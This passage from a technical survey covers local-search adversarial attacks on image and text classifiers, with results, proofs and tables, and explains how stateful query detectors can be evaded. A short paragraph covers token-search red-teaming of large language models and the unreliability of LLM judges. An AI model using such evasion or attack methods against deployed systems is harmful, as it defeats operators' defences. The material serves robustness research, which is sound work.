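| single pixel | 462 | 2,292 | 3,143 |
| 2 by 2 | 301 | 1,156 | 2,292 |
| 4 by 4 | 247 | 963 | 1,808 |
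| 8 by 8 | 255 | 935 | 1,565 |
| 16 by 16 | 259 | 946 | 1,591 |

Success rates changed little, staying between 47.4% and 47.7% on the defended CIFAR-10 network and rising from 81.3% to 83.9% on the SVHN one. So for this attack, changing blocks of pixels mostly reduces the number of queries needed, and adds few successes beyond those achieved by changing single pixels within the same limit of 20,000 queries.

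### When additions help less and less

Seeing the attack as a choice of a set connects it to a well-studied property called submodularity. Let F(S) be the loss when the blocks in S are at +ε and the rest at −ε. F is submodular if, for every set A contained in a set B and every block e outside B,

F(A ∪ {e}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {e}) − F(B).

The condition means that adding e helps less the more blocks the set already holds. If the effects of blocks add up, the two sides are equal, so the condition still holds.

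Local search has a guarantee when F is submodular and never negative. Suppose no single addition or removal improves S. By diminishing returns, no set inside S and no set containing S can then have a higher loss than S. Let C be the best set of all, and V the set of all blocks. Submodularity also means that F(A) + F(B) ≥ F(A ∪ B) + F(A ∩ B) for any two sets. Using this twice and dropping two terms that can't be negative gives

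F(S ∪ C) + F(S ∩ C) + F(V \ S) ≥ F(C).

S is a subset of S ∪ C and a superset of S ∩ C, so each of the first two terms is at most F(S). Hence 2F(S) + F(V \ S) ≥ F(C), and either S or its complement reaches at least a third of the best possible loss. The complement is the same perturbation with every sign reversed, so checking it takes one query.

*A Deterministic Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions* (2015) credits the one-third result to Feige and colleagues. According to *A Tight Combinatorial Algorithm for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (2012), they also raised the fraction to 2/5 with a randomised local search and showed that no method that only queries the function's values can guarantee more than 1/2. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) describes a later randomised method that reaches this limit. The method updates two sets together, one starting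 empty and the other full.

A third of the best loss may not be enough to fool the network. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, so if the best set has a loss of 3, it lowers that probability to 5%. The guarantee ensures only a loss of 1, which is a probability of 37% and can still be the highest of any class. With ten classes, the guarantee ensures a misclassification only if the best loss exceeds 6.9, which means a true-class probability below about one in a thousand.

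### Do real networks satisfy the condition?

The loss does not exactly satisfy diminishing returns, the condition that a pixel change gains no more after other changes than before them. Moon and colleagues give a counterexample with two pixels and a single logistic unit, in which changing the second pixel raises the loss by 0.57 on its own and by 1.43 after the first. Each change lowers the unit's score by the same amount, from 2 to 0 to −2, and the second raises the loss more only because the cross-entropy loss is curved. The condition would hold if the objective were the fall in score. Local search would still find the pair, because each change also helps on its own.

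A harder case needs two pixels that help only together. Let a and b be 1 if the attacker flips the corresponding pixel and 0 otherwise, and suppose the margin is

m = 0.5 + 0.1(a + b) − max(0, a + b − 1).

The last term is a ReLU neuron, which outputs zero unless its input is positive. Here, its input is positive only when both pixels have flipped. Flipping either pixel alone raises the margin from 0.5 to 0.6, but flipping both lowers it to −0.3 and makes the network misclassify the image. The gain from flipping the second pixel is −0.1 on its own and +0.9 after the first, which violates submodularity. A search that flips one pixel at a time therefore stops at its starting point. Flipping a block that contains both pixels would succeed in one move, provided they need to change in the same direction.

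Moon and colleagues extend the guarantee to functions that are only approximately submodular by subtracting a penalty. The penalty is the worst violation for any pair of blocks times a factor that grows roughly with the square of the number of blocks. With 192 blocks, and sets S and C that each hold half the blocks and overlap in a quarter of them, that factor is 9,168. If even one pair of blocks gains 0.001 more together than separately, the bound can fall by 9.2, which is about the loss on an image whose true class has a probability of one in ten thousand. The extended guarantee is therefore probably uninformative for real networks.

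*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) proves submodularity for two simple text classifiers, a word-level convolutional network and a recurrent network, under different conditions. The convolutional proof requires every allowed change to raise the output of every filter, which excludes changes that hurt the attack when made alone. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) found a direct violation of submodularity on BERT, a much larger language model, where the same word change gained 0.0024 when added to a smaller set of changes and 0.0281 when added to a larger one.

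Still, the violations may be too small to matter much. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, Moon and colleagues' local search reached slightly higher losses than white-box PGD. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports nearly additive pixel effects, which also suggests that the violations are small, although that study changed a few pixels by large amounts, not whole blocks by ε. These results are a better reason to expect local search to work than the one-third guarantee.

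### Square Attack

The block attack uses a fixed grid and must test many blocks before it changes anything. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) removes both restrictions by using each query to test a random change.

The state is an image in which every value is ε above or below the original, except where that would leave the valid range. The first image has vertical stripes one pixel wide, with a random sign for each colour channel in each stripe. In each move, the attack picks a square at a random position, draws one sign for each of the three colour channels, and sets every value in the square to ε above or below the original, according to its channel's sign. It keeps the new image only if its margin is lower than the best so far. A later square can overwrite an earlier one, so the final pattern can be much more complicated than a few squares.

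The first squares cover 5% of the image. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. On a 224 by 224 image, the side of the square starts at 50 pixels, drops to 13 after 1,000 queries and is 3 for the last 2,000. The schedule scales with the budget.

Squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer slides a small filter over the image. A change can affect a filter's output most if it covers the filter's whole window, and among shapes with the same number of pixels, a square contains the most such windows. A 6 by 6 square contains 16 windows of 3 by 3, a 3 by 12 strip contains 10, and 36 pixels scattered over a large image almost certainly contain none. This argument concerns only the largest possible effect on one layer, so the experiments are stronger evidence. The table lists the number of queries on ResNet-50 with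 ε = 0.05, always from the striped start.

| Shape of each change | Signs | Average queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| scattered pixels | independent | 401 | 48 |
| scattered pixels | one per colour channel | 339 | 53 |
| square | independent | 153 | 15 |
| rectangle | one per colour channel | 93 | 16 |
| square | one per colour channel | 73 | 11 |

Every version found an adversarial input for every image within 10,000 queries. Grouping made the attack faster, as it did with DeepSearch, and here it was more than five times faster on images where scattered changes also succeeded. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the final version's average from 73 queries to 91.

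At the time, Square Attack was the most efficient score-based attack on ImageNet. With ε = 0.05, it failed on 0.3% of images on Inception v3 and averaged 197 queries. On ResNet-50 and VGG-16 it failed on 0.0% of images and averaged 73 and 31 queries, respectively. The Inception v3 average is well below Moon and colleagues' 722, but the two teams attacked different copies of the network and different samples of images.

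On VGG-16 the median number of queries was one, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images, before any search. These figures therefore reflect the fragility of undefended networks at ε = 0.05 as much as the quality of the search. Square Attack later became one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also built a version of the attack that limits the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed images, so all pixels share one budget. Each move picks two square windows, erases the perturbation in one and uses the freed budget in the other. This version failed on 7.1% of images for Inception v3 and less than 1% for the other two networks.

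### Sparse-RS

When the attacker may change only k pixels, a large coloured square would use up all k at once. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) keeps the random proposals and the acceptance rule but changes groups of pixels that need not be neighbours.

The state is a set of exactly k changed pixels, where k is the full budget, and their colours. Each changed pixel takes one of the eight extreme colours, with every channel at 0 or 1. The search begins with k random pixels in random extreme colours. A move restores some of the changed pixels to their original values and changes the same number of new pixels to random extreme colours. The attack keeps the new image only if it has a lower margin.

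The attack swaps fewer pixels per move as the run goes on. In the ImageNet tests with a budget of 10,000 queries, it first swaps 15% of the changed pixels at a time. The share drops to 7.5% after 50 queries, 3.75% after 1,000 and 1.5% after 8,000, with a few smaller steps in between. Every move swaps at least one pixel. With k = 150, a move swaps about 22 pixels at first and two at the end. The early moves are simple large neighbourhood steps that change many pixels together but choose the replacements at random.

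The original tests used 500 ImageNet images:

| Network | Changed pixels | Success rate | Average queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 50 | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| VGG-16 | 150 | 100% | 171 | 25 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| ResNet-50 | 150 | 100% | 359 | 49 |

The best competing black-box attack in the same test, a PGD variant that estimates the gradient, succeeded against VGG-16 on 49.1% of images when limited to 50 pixels. In 2020, Sparse-RS also beat the white-box attacks in most of its tests.

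These averages include failed runs, unlike those for Square Attack. On VGG-16 with 50 pixels, the 2.4% of runs that failed used 10,000 queries each, which accounts for 240 of the average of 737 queries. Successful runs averaged about 510.

Croce and colleagues also let the attack place one 20 by 20 patch with any content, alternating between moving the patch and changing its colours. With the same budget, it succeeded on 87.8% of images against VGG-16. This attack changes eight times as many pixels as the 50-pixel attack but was less successful, presumably because the pixels must stay together. Square Attack benefits from square moves partly because its final perturbation doesn't have to be a square.

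### Newer searches over groups

Recent work mostly changes how the search chooses its groups or its proposals. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) replaces squares with superpixels, which are areas of neighbouring pixels that follow the content of the image, so the edges of the perturbation can match edges in the picture. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) keeps the squares but uses a population-based optimiser to tune their positions and sizes. The paper still uses Square Attack's original ImageNet results as a baseline. Failure rates in those tests are already 0.3% or less, which leaves almost no room for a better success rate, so a new method can only save queries.

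### Defences that watch the queries

Local search can be recognised because it sends many nearly identical queries. Once Square Attack is down to 3 by 3 squares, each query differs from the current image in at most 27 of 150,528 values. Ordinary users rarely send thousands of near-copies of one picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) therefore trained a network to recognise similar queries, and found that this defence easily detected the leading attacks of the time.

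Such defences are called stateful because they keep a record of past queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design, which reduces each query to a short list of features and rejects the query or bans the account if the list is too close to one in the record. The 2019 detector keeps a separate record for each account, so an attacker can evade it by opening many accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) adds that the detector catches only a small share of an attack's queries. Blacklight instead keeps one record for all users and stores hashes, which are quick to compare.

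According to the 2023 study of trade-offs, Blacklight cut the success rate of leading black-box attacks to as low as 0%. But it does not make the network itself more robust. The adversarial inputs still exist, and an attacker with the weights can find them without sending a query. A black-box attacker can sometimes evade a detector that compares queries too, because the stripes may succeed on the first query, when the detector has no earlier one to compare it with.

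Attackers can also adapt to stateful detectors. The 2019 paper introduced query blinding, a general way to evade them, and *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) argues that later designs remain vulnerable. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that an attacker can adjust the size and direction of each change to keep successive queries just dissimilar enough to avoid detection. Square Attack would probably have to give up the small squares it uses late in a run, so it might still succeed less often while evading the detector. The 0% is therefore best read as a result against attackers who ignore the defence.

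Making the detector stricter creates false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are harmless but look almost identical. To reduce such errors, *Query Provenance Analysis* examines the history of queries instead of single pairs. Boundary detection instead flags accounts that send many images whose two most likely classes have nearly equal probabilities. A local search produces such images as its margin approaches zero, but by then it may be only a few queries from success.

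Other defences interfere with the attack's measurements. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) both target score-based attacks, and the latter is meant to withstand attackers who adapt. Even simple random noise can mislead local search. Suppose a new square lowers the true margin by 0.01, but the defence adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every margin it reports. Comparing one reading of each image then favours the better image only about 56% of the time. Square Attack also keeps its lowest reading as the value to beat, so one falsely low reading can make it reject real improvements for a long time. The attacker can average repeated readings, but reducing the noise to a tenth takes 100 queries per image, and identical queries are the easiest kind for a stateful defence to detect.

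## Changing words in a text

An attacker cannot change a word by a small amount, the way they can raise a pixel by 4/255. A language network turns each word into an embedding, a list of typically several hundred numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. A small step along this gradient moves "good" to a point that belongs to no word. The nearest real word is usually still "good", and a step long enough to reach another word may leave the region where the gradient is accurate. Local search avoids this problem by testing only real words.

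An attack that replaces words with substitutes can't test every combination. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of changed versions as (T + 1)^W − 1 for a text with W words and T substitutes for each. For 20 words and ten substitutes, that is about 7 × 10^20 texts. Only 200 of them differ from the original in a single word, so one round of local search takes little computation.

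### One choice for each word

*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treats the state as a choice, for each word, between the original and the substitutes on its list. A move adds a substitution, removes one, or exchanges one substitute for another. In the paper's example, "I love this movie", the substitutes are "like" and "favor" for "love", and "film" and "picture" for "movie". From "I like this movie", the attack can add "film" or "picture", restore "love", or exchange "like" for "favor". Every state has as many neighbours as there are substitutes in total, which is four here.

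Read literally, the printed algorithm also allows replacing a change at one position with a change at another, such as restoring "love" while changing "movie" to "film". But Liu and colleagues' examples and query count fit only changes to a single word.

*PivotAttack* (2026) takes as substitutes the words nearest to the original in an embedding space designed to keep synonyms together and antonyms apart. Ordinary embeddings often put "good" close to "bad" because the two words appear in similar sentences. Other attacks find substitutes in WordNet, a database of synonyms and related words, or HowNet, which describes words by shared units of meaning.

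Filters then remove unsuitable candidates. A substitute may have to be the same part of speech as the original word, and a second network may have to rate the original and changed sentences as similar. Some attacks also run a grammar checker or cap the share of changed words. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts such constraints into four kinds: preserving meaning, preserving grammar, limiting how many characters change, and not looking suspicious to a reader.

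Together, the lists and filters define the perturbation set. For images, a limit of 4/255 almost guarantees that a picture of a cat still shows a cat, but no filter gives the same assurance that a favourable review is still favourable after its words are changed.

### The word-level local search and its guarantee

Liu and colleagues' search starts from the original text. In each round it queries the network on every neighbour and moves to the best one if that improves the score. It stops when the network gives a wrong answer or no neighbour is better. The score is usually one minus the probability of the true class, or the probability of a chosen wrong class.

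The guarantee extends the one for Moon and colleagues' block search to problems where each word can have only one substitute. Let f(S) be the score for a set S of substitutions, C the best allowed set, and V the set of all substitutes. If no move improves S, then

2f(S) + f(V \ S) ≥ f(C) + a correction,

where the correction can be dropped if f is submodular, as for the block search. V \ S usually does not describe a text, because it contains several substitutes for the same word. Liu and colleagues set f to zero for such impossible sets. When some word has at least three substitutes, f(V \ S) is therefore zero, and S reaches at least half the best possible score.

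Half of f(C) is not enough in a two-class problem, such as telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, because a misclassification needs a score above 0.5 and half of f(C) cannot exceed 0.5.

The assumption that f is submodular is also a problem. Suppose a, b and c are substitutes for the same word, and f({a}) is positive. Adding b to {a} makes an impossible set, so f falls to zero. Adding b to {a, c}, which is already impossible, leaves f at zero. Submodularity requires an addition to raise f for the smaller set at least as much as for the larger one, but here it lowers f for the smaller set and doesn't change it for the larger one. So f can't be submodular if a word has three substitutes and any of them gives a positive score on its own, which means the one-half guarantee covers essentially no real classifier.

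Liu and colleagues checked 300 texts and found one for which the submodularity condition held. They don't claim that real networks are submodular. For a single film-review sentence, they also enumerated every allowed text, and the search came close to the best score. That is encouraging, but the case for the method depends on its test results.

### Results on 26 networks

Liu and colleagues took five published attacks, kept their substitutes and filters, and replaced only the search. The tests covered sentiment analysis, textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), news classification, question answering and machine translation, with eight datasets and 26 networks. Inputs had 10 to 100 words, and an attack that changed more than 25% of the words counted as a failure.

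The local search had the higher success rate in 25 of the 26 comparisons. The table shows a selection of these, with the average number of queries listed after each success rate. IMDB, SST-2 and MR contain film reviews, and SNLI is an entailment dataset. LSTMs are recurrent networks, an older design than BERT.

| Search replaced | Dataset and network | Original search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
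| Particle swarm | IMDB, BERT | 94.78%, 5,375 | 94.16%, 4,332 |
| Particle swarm | SST-2, BERT | 89.40%, 1,642 | 89.57%, 344 |
| Particle swarm | SNLI, BERT | 76.39%, 2,151 | 76.43%, 233 |
| Genetic algorithm | IMDB, LSTM | 94.63%, 2,257 | 99.33%, 665 |
| Word ranking | MR, BERT | 78.59%, 128 | 92.94%, 614 |
| Word ranking | SNLI, BERT | 88.90%, 69 | 95.85%, 279 |

Particle swarm optimisation and genetic algorithms both improve a population of texts, here 60. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) introduced the particle swarm attack, in which each text takes words from the best texts found so far.

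Liu and colleagues' claim that their search usually cuts queries by an order of magnitude applies only to comparisons with population methods, and even there it overstates the savings. Only three of the eight comparisons with these methods showed a ninefold or greater reduction, and against particle swarm the reduction ranged from 1.2-fold to 12-fold. The savings were smallest on IMDB, where the reviews are long and each round has to test every substitute for every word.

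Ranking words by importance takes far fewer queries than local search. The attack TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), deletes each word in turn and measures how much worse the classifier does. It then goes through the words from most to least important and picks the best substitute for each. Like GreedyPixel, it fixes the order at the start. Local search needed four to six times as many queries as TextFooler's ranking, but its success rate was 5 to 14 percentage points higher.

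Most of that gain probably comes from reconsidering every word in each round, and little from being able to undo a change. For the six particle swarm comparisons, Liu and colleagues also ran a version that could only add substitutions. Its success rate was 0.1 to 3.0 points lower than the full version's.

### The substitutes matter more than the search

A longer list of substitutes or a looser filter makes every search more successful. Attack designers often change the list, the filters and the search together, so a higher success rate may come entirely from the list or the filters. Yoo and colleagues separated these effects by running several searches on the same three sets of allowed texts. The table shows the results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with queries averaged here over successful attacks only. Beam search works like greedy search but keeps the best eight texts after each round instead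 of one.

| Search | Embedding neighbours | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 29.9%, 61 | 53.9%, 118 | 72.3%, 279 |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7%, 189 | 54.3%, 238 | 91.9%, 364 |
| Greedy, all words each round | 39.5%, 810 | 63.2%, 1,480 | 93.2%, 3,668 |
| Beam search | 42.7%, 5,546 | 67.3%, 9,674 | 95.6%, 19,810 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6%, 5,098 | 62.1%, 8,257 | 89.3%, 11,015 |
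| Particle swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 74.9%, 28,971 | 96.6%, 62,346 |

The best search with embedding neighbours did worse than visiting words in random order with WordNet. The two word lists were also used with different filters, so the gap in results reflects both the lists and the filters.

Within each column, methods that used more queries mostly had higher success rates. But over all their tests except one outlier, particle swarm needed 6.3 times as many queries as beam search to raise the success rate by about one percentage point. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking for long texts and beam search for short ones. They also ranked words by the size of the gradient, which requires white-box access. With HowNet on Yelp, this gave a success rate of 77.6%, compared with 91.9% when they ranked words by deleting each one and measuring the result.

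All of these searches could change each word only once, so the benchmark doesn't cover Liu and colleagues' remove and exchange moves. It does show why it was important that they kept each attack's original substitutes.

Morris and colleagues found that an earlier comparison had attributed to the search method a difference caused by the constraints on word substitutes. TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than an older genetic attack, but it accepted substitutes with an embedding similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack required at least 0.75. When both searches used TextFooler's constraints on the MR dataset, the genetic search had the higher success rate, 95.0% compared with 91.1%, but needed over 40 times as many queries.

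Tightening TextFooler's filters until people agreed, on average, that the changes preserved meaning cut its success against BERT on five datasets from between 85.0% and 95.1% to between 5.3% and 14.8%. The stricter filters required a word similarity of at least 0.9, a sentence similarity of at least 0.98 and no new grammatical errors. Under these filters, switching to the genetic search raised the success rate on MR by only 1.4 points. The original high success rates were therefore due more to loose filters than to clever search. The strict filters probably exclude some harmless substitutions too, so 5% to 15% may understate how fragile BERT is.

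### Searching with labels only

Liu and colleagues' search needs the network's scores, whereas *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) needs only its labels. Like label-only image attacks, it starts from an input that the network already gets wrong, which it finds by changing many words at random until the label changes. It then uses local search to make the perturbation smaller, learning which words matter from the substitutions that changed the label earlier in the run.

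In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that label-only attacks often settle one position and move to the next without ever returning. Their attack can revisit positions. It estimates each candidate's quality before using a query on it, and sometimes accepts a worse one, much as simulated annealing does. With 50 queries per short film review, it fooled BERT by changing 14.0% of the words on average, compared with 21.6% for the next-best label-only attack. With 150 queries the gap narrowed to 12.1% against 14.4%, so the greedy attacks were mostly slower to find small changes. All the attacks started from the same kind of random perturbation and had the same success rate, so this comparison measures only the size of the change.

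Different searches also succeed on different inputs, so a single attack can miss many adversarial inputs that another would find under the same limits. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) ran seven label-only attacks, allowing each at most 1,000 queries and 10% of words changed, and requiring a sentence similarity of at least 0.9. Against a small convolutional network on SST-2, the best single attack succeeded on 36.5% of inputs, while three attacks run in sequence within the same total budget succeeded on 52.3%. On Qwen2.5, a large language model fine-tuned as a classifier, the figures were 37.5% and 42.0%.

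Some of these successes are barely English. One altered review that passed Chen and colleagues' similarity filter begins "coldly are now two signs".

### Whether the meaning survives

Attack success rates are based on the assumption that changing the words leaves the correct label the same. Morris and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and a human reader might well judge the new text negative too.

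Searching makes this problem worse. Suppose 1% of the texts that pass the filter have a different meaning from the original. A good classifier will correctly change its answer on many of them, and the attack will count each change as a success. Because the search looks for changed answers, these texts can make up far more than 1% of what it finds.

In the largest human study here, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people about texts from nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. For two of the attacks, the share of altered texts given the original label was 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial texts and 21.4% of the originals.

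Other studies reported more favourable results. *Is BERT Really Robust?* found that people gave the original and altered texts the same label in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people's accuracy on IMDB fell by only 2% after the attack. However, a text can keep its label even when the word substitutions are poor. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people tended to disagree that the substituted words preserved the meaning.

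The type of text probably explains part of the difference. Guo and colleagues showed altered reviews to ten volunteers, who gave the original label to between 62.8% and 70.4% of short reviews and between 64.4% and 90.6% of long ones, depending on the attack. A long review usually states its opinion more than once, while a short one may depend on a single adjective. The share of changed words seems a less reliable guide, since Dyrmishi and colleagues found that it did not affect whether people kept the original label.

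Liu and colleagues ran a smaller check of their own local search, with three volunteers and 100 texts per method. The label chosen by most volunteers was correct for 78% of the texts changed by local search, 79% of those changed by particle swarm search and 87% of the originals. Local search was more efficient than particle swarm search and did not noticeably damage the texts more, but the substitute words available to both searches still allowed some loss of meaning.

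### Large language models

Robustness tests of large language models use the same form of search on tokens, the words and word fragments that these models process. A tester who has the weights can use the gradient to find promising token changes, then measure the loss to choose which one to keep. Success is harder to judge than for a classifier because the output is free text with no single correct label. Testers often use another language model to judge whether a response is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that, on average, they were only slightly better than a coin flip and substantially overestimated attack success. Judges can disagree because a response may be vague, incomplete or wrong, and because they may have different thresholds for harm. A search that tries many candidates can also select responses that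 the judge wrongly counts as successes, so a higher score may reflect the judge's mistakes rather than a weaker model.

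## Moving between the linear regions of a network

A search over pixels or words uses only the scores the network gives to inputs. An attacker who has the weights can also use the network's internal structure. Many networks consist of simple units that are either on or off, and as long as no unit switches, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The worst input to a weighted sum is easy to compute, so the hard part is finding the right combination of on and off units.

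### Neurons that are on or off

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron computes t, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(t) = max(0, t). The neuron is on when t is positive and off when t is negative. The activation pattern of an input records whether each neuron is on or off, and a linear region is the set of all inputs that share a pattern.

A network with one input and three neurons is enough to show this. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

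f(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 0.5),

so that an attack succeeds where f is below zero. Three neurons allow eight patterns on paper, but only three of them cover any stretch of the interval:

| Region | Neurons that are on | f(x) | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | first | 0.2 − x | 0.2 at x = 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | second | 0.2 + x | 0.2 at x = 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | second and third | 1.7 − 2x | −0.3 at x = 1 |

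In each region f is a straight line, and the lines meet at the edges because a ReLU's output never jumps.

Larger networks behave the same way, as Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, work out. Let W₁ and b₁ hold the weights and constants of the first layer, and let D₁ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The first layer outputs D₁(W₁x + b₁), so the neurons of the second layer compute

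W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

before their own ReLUs. While D₁ stays the same, this is again a weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant. Repeating the step layer by layer gives such a formula for every neuron and, at the end, for every class score.

The formulas also describe the region's edges. Each neuron's sum must be at least zero if the neuron is on and at most zero if it is off. A network with 10,000 neurons therefore gives 10,000 linear inequalities, and the inputs that satisfy them all form a polytope, a shape with flat sides.

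### The lowest margin in one region

The margin is the true class's lead over its closest rival. Inside a region, the lead over each rival is linear, so the attacker can minimise each lead separately and keep the lowest result. Each minimisation is a linear program, in which a weighted sum is minimised subject to linear inequalities. These inequalities describe the region's edges and the perturbation set. If each image value can change by at most ε, the perturbation set adds only two inequalities per value.

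Every local minimum of a linear program is also a global minimum, so standard solvers find the optimum. A limit on Euclidean distance makes one constraint curved, but the problem remains convex and solvers still handle it well. The method fails with a limit on the number of changed pixels, because the attacker again has to choose which pixels to change.

A network with 100 neurons has about 10^30 conceivable patterns, and although most of them match no input, the rest still give too many regions to search them all. In *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) search the regions systematically, starting from the region of the original image and always crossing the nearest edge not yet crossed, so the first decision boundary they reach is provably the nearest. On two small networks that tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, with 40 and 70 neurons, this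 took between 1 and 22 seconds per image on average. On another with three layers of 20 neurons, five minutes were not enough. An attack on a network of practical size can visit only a tiny fraction of its regions.

### Which regions are neighbours

Two regions are adjacent if they share a side. Jordan and colleagues prove that crossing a shared side switches exactly one neuron on or off, barring coincidences in the weights. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), a study of copying networks from their answers, defines adjacent regions as those that differ in the state of exactly one neuron. The three-neuron network has one of these coincidences at x = 0, where the first neuron switches off and the second switches on.

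A natural local search over linear regions flips a neuron at each move instead of a pixel. Such moves should be able to reach adversarial inputs, at least from other adversarial inputs. The network's scores don't jump at the boundary between two regions, so a misclassified area that reaches that boundary will usually continue on the other side. *MoCo-EA* (2026) uses this argument, as intuition rather than proof, to suggest that adversarial areas stretch across many regions rather than forming only isolated pockets.

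In practice it is hard to say which region comes next, because the optimum of a linear program normally lies at a corner, where many sides meet. If k neurons have a sum of exactly zero there, up to 2^k regions can touch the corner, or about a million for k = 20. Croce and Hein considered following the decision boundary from one region to the next but rejected the idea for this reason. They add that an attacker who could check every neighbouring region would still be stuck if all of them were worse.

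### Croce and Hein's randomised attack

Their attack starts from an adversarial input, as the label-only attacks do, and tries to bring it closer to the original image. It picks random points near the images it already has and, within the linear region containing each point, finds the misclassified input closest to the original in Euclidean distance. This is a quadratic program, since the squared distance is quadratic. The searches in earlier sections mostly minimised the margin instead.

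A run goes as follows:

1. Take an adversarial image from DeepFool, a fast gradient attack, and use binary search to move it towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary. Solve the region that contains the original image as well, in case it holds something better.
2. Explore. Keep a pool of ten adversarial images, which may be up to 1.5 times as far from the original as the best one. Draw ten random points around each, solve their regions, and replace the worst images in the pool with better ones. Do this five times.
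3. Search locally, by drawing ten points around the best image only.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice more with a smaller sampling radius.

This comes to at most 1,531 regions per image. Like simulated annealing, the pool lets the search continue from images that are not the best so far.

The attack draws each random point's distance from the current image uniformly, instead of drawing points uniformly from a ball around the image. In 784 dimensions, the size of an MNIST image, more than half of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.1% of its radius. Points drawn uniformly from the ball would therefore nearly all lie close to its surface, and the search would rarely test points near the current image. Random points also fall into large regions more often than small ones. Croce and Hein consider this an advantage because it covers more of the input space with the same number of programs.

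The first test of the attack used two networks small enough for an exact solver, with 50 and 65 neurons. For both networks, the attack found the nearest adversarial input on all 50 MNIST images. It took about two seconds or less per image, while the exact solver took more than 1,000 seconds. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong gradient attack that also minimises distance, found adversarial inputs that were on average 2.7% and 6.9% farther away than the nearest one, and about 45% farther in the worst case.

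The main tests covered 18 networks with one, five or ten layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs, with and without adversarial training. On 16 of them, the Carlini–Wagner images were farther from the originals than those from Croce and Hein's method, by 1.3% to 9.0% on average. Croce and Hein count a 17th win on a network where the Carlini–Wagner attack failed on 12.2% of the images, although the images it did find were very slightly closer on average. The Carlini–Wagner attack did better on the remaining network, a ten-layer one trained on MNIST.

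The gain of a few per cent in distance is modest, and it hides large differences on single images in both directions. For one MNIST image, the Carlini–Wagner attack found an adversarial input at 27% of the distance that the region search had reached. To test whether the region search was stuck or just slow, Croce and Hein took 79 images from one network on which it did more than 5% worse than the Carlini–Wagner attack. They ran the region search six more times on these images, starting each run from the last result. It overtook the Carlini–Wagner attack on 24 images but was still behind on the other 55 after seven runs. The search had not converged by the fifth run, which shortened the distance for one image by almost a third.

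### The version for larger networks

The 2018 attack handled networks with about 10,000 neurons. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) extended it to convolutional and residual networks with up to 2.9 million. The obstacle was memory, because the inequalities that define one region need a coefficient for each combination of neuron and input value. For the largest network and a CIFAR-10 image, that is almost 9 billion coefficients, or about 35 gigabytes.

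Their new solver needs only the products of that huge matrix with single vectors, which it computes with forward and backward passes through the network, so it never has to write out the inequalities. It also works on the dual problem, a companion problem whose value cannot exceed the smallest distance in the region. Once this value passes the best distance found so far, the region can't contain a closer adversarial input, and the attack drops it. Together these changes made solving a region about a thousand times faster.

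The search became simpler: it has no pool and samples only around the best image, mostly on the side facing the original. At one of the two settings used, half the sampled points lie within 1.6% of the current distance. The attack stores the activation patterns it has visited and skips any that recur. It starts from training images of the most likely wrong classes instead of DeepFool's output, and checks 400 or 500 regions per start.

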